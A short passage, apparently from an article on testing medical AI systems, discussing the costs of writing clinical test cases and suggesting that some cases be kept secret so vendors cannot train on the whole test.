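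Running the prompts costs little. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 short answers from online models. Most of the expense is clinicians' time to write the cases, record the guidance and check the scores. A single hospital could hardly afford 500 cases for every important drug, but a vendor could spread the cost over all its customers, and a regulator could commission one set for everyone. Whoever writes the cases should keep some secret, so that a vendor can't train its system on the whole test.
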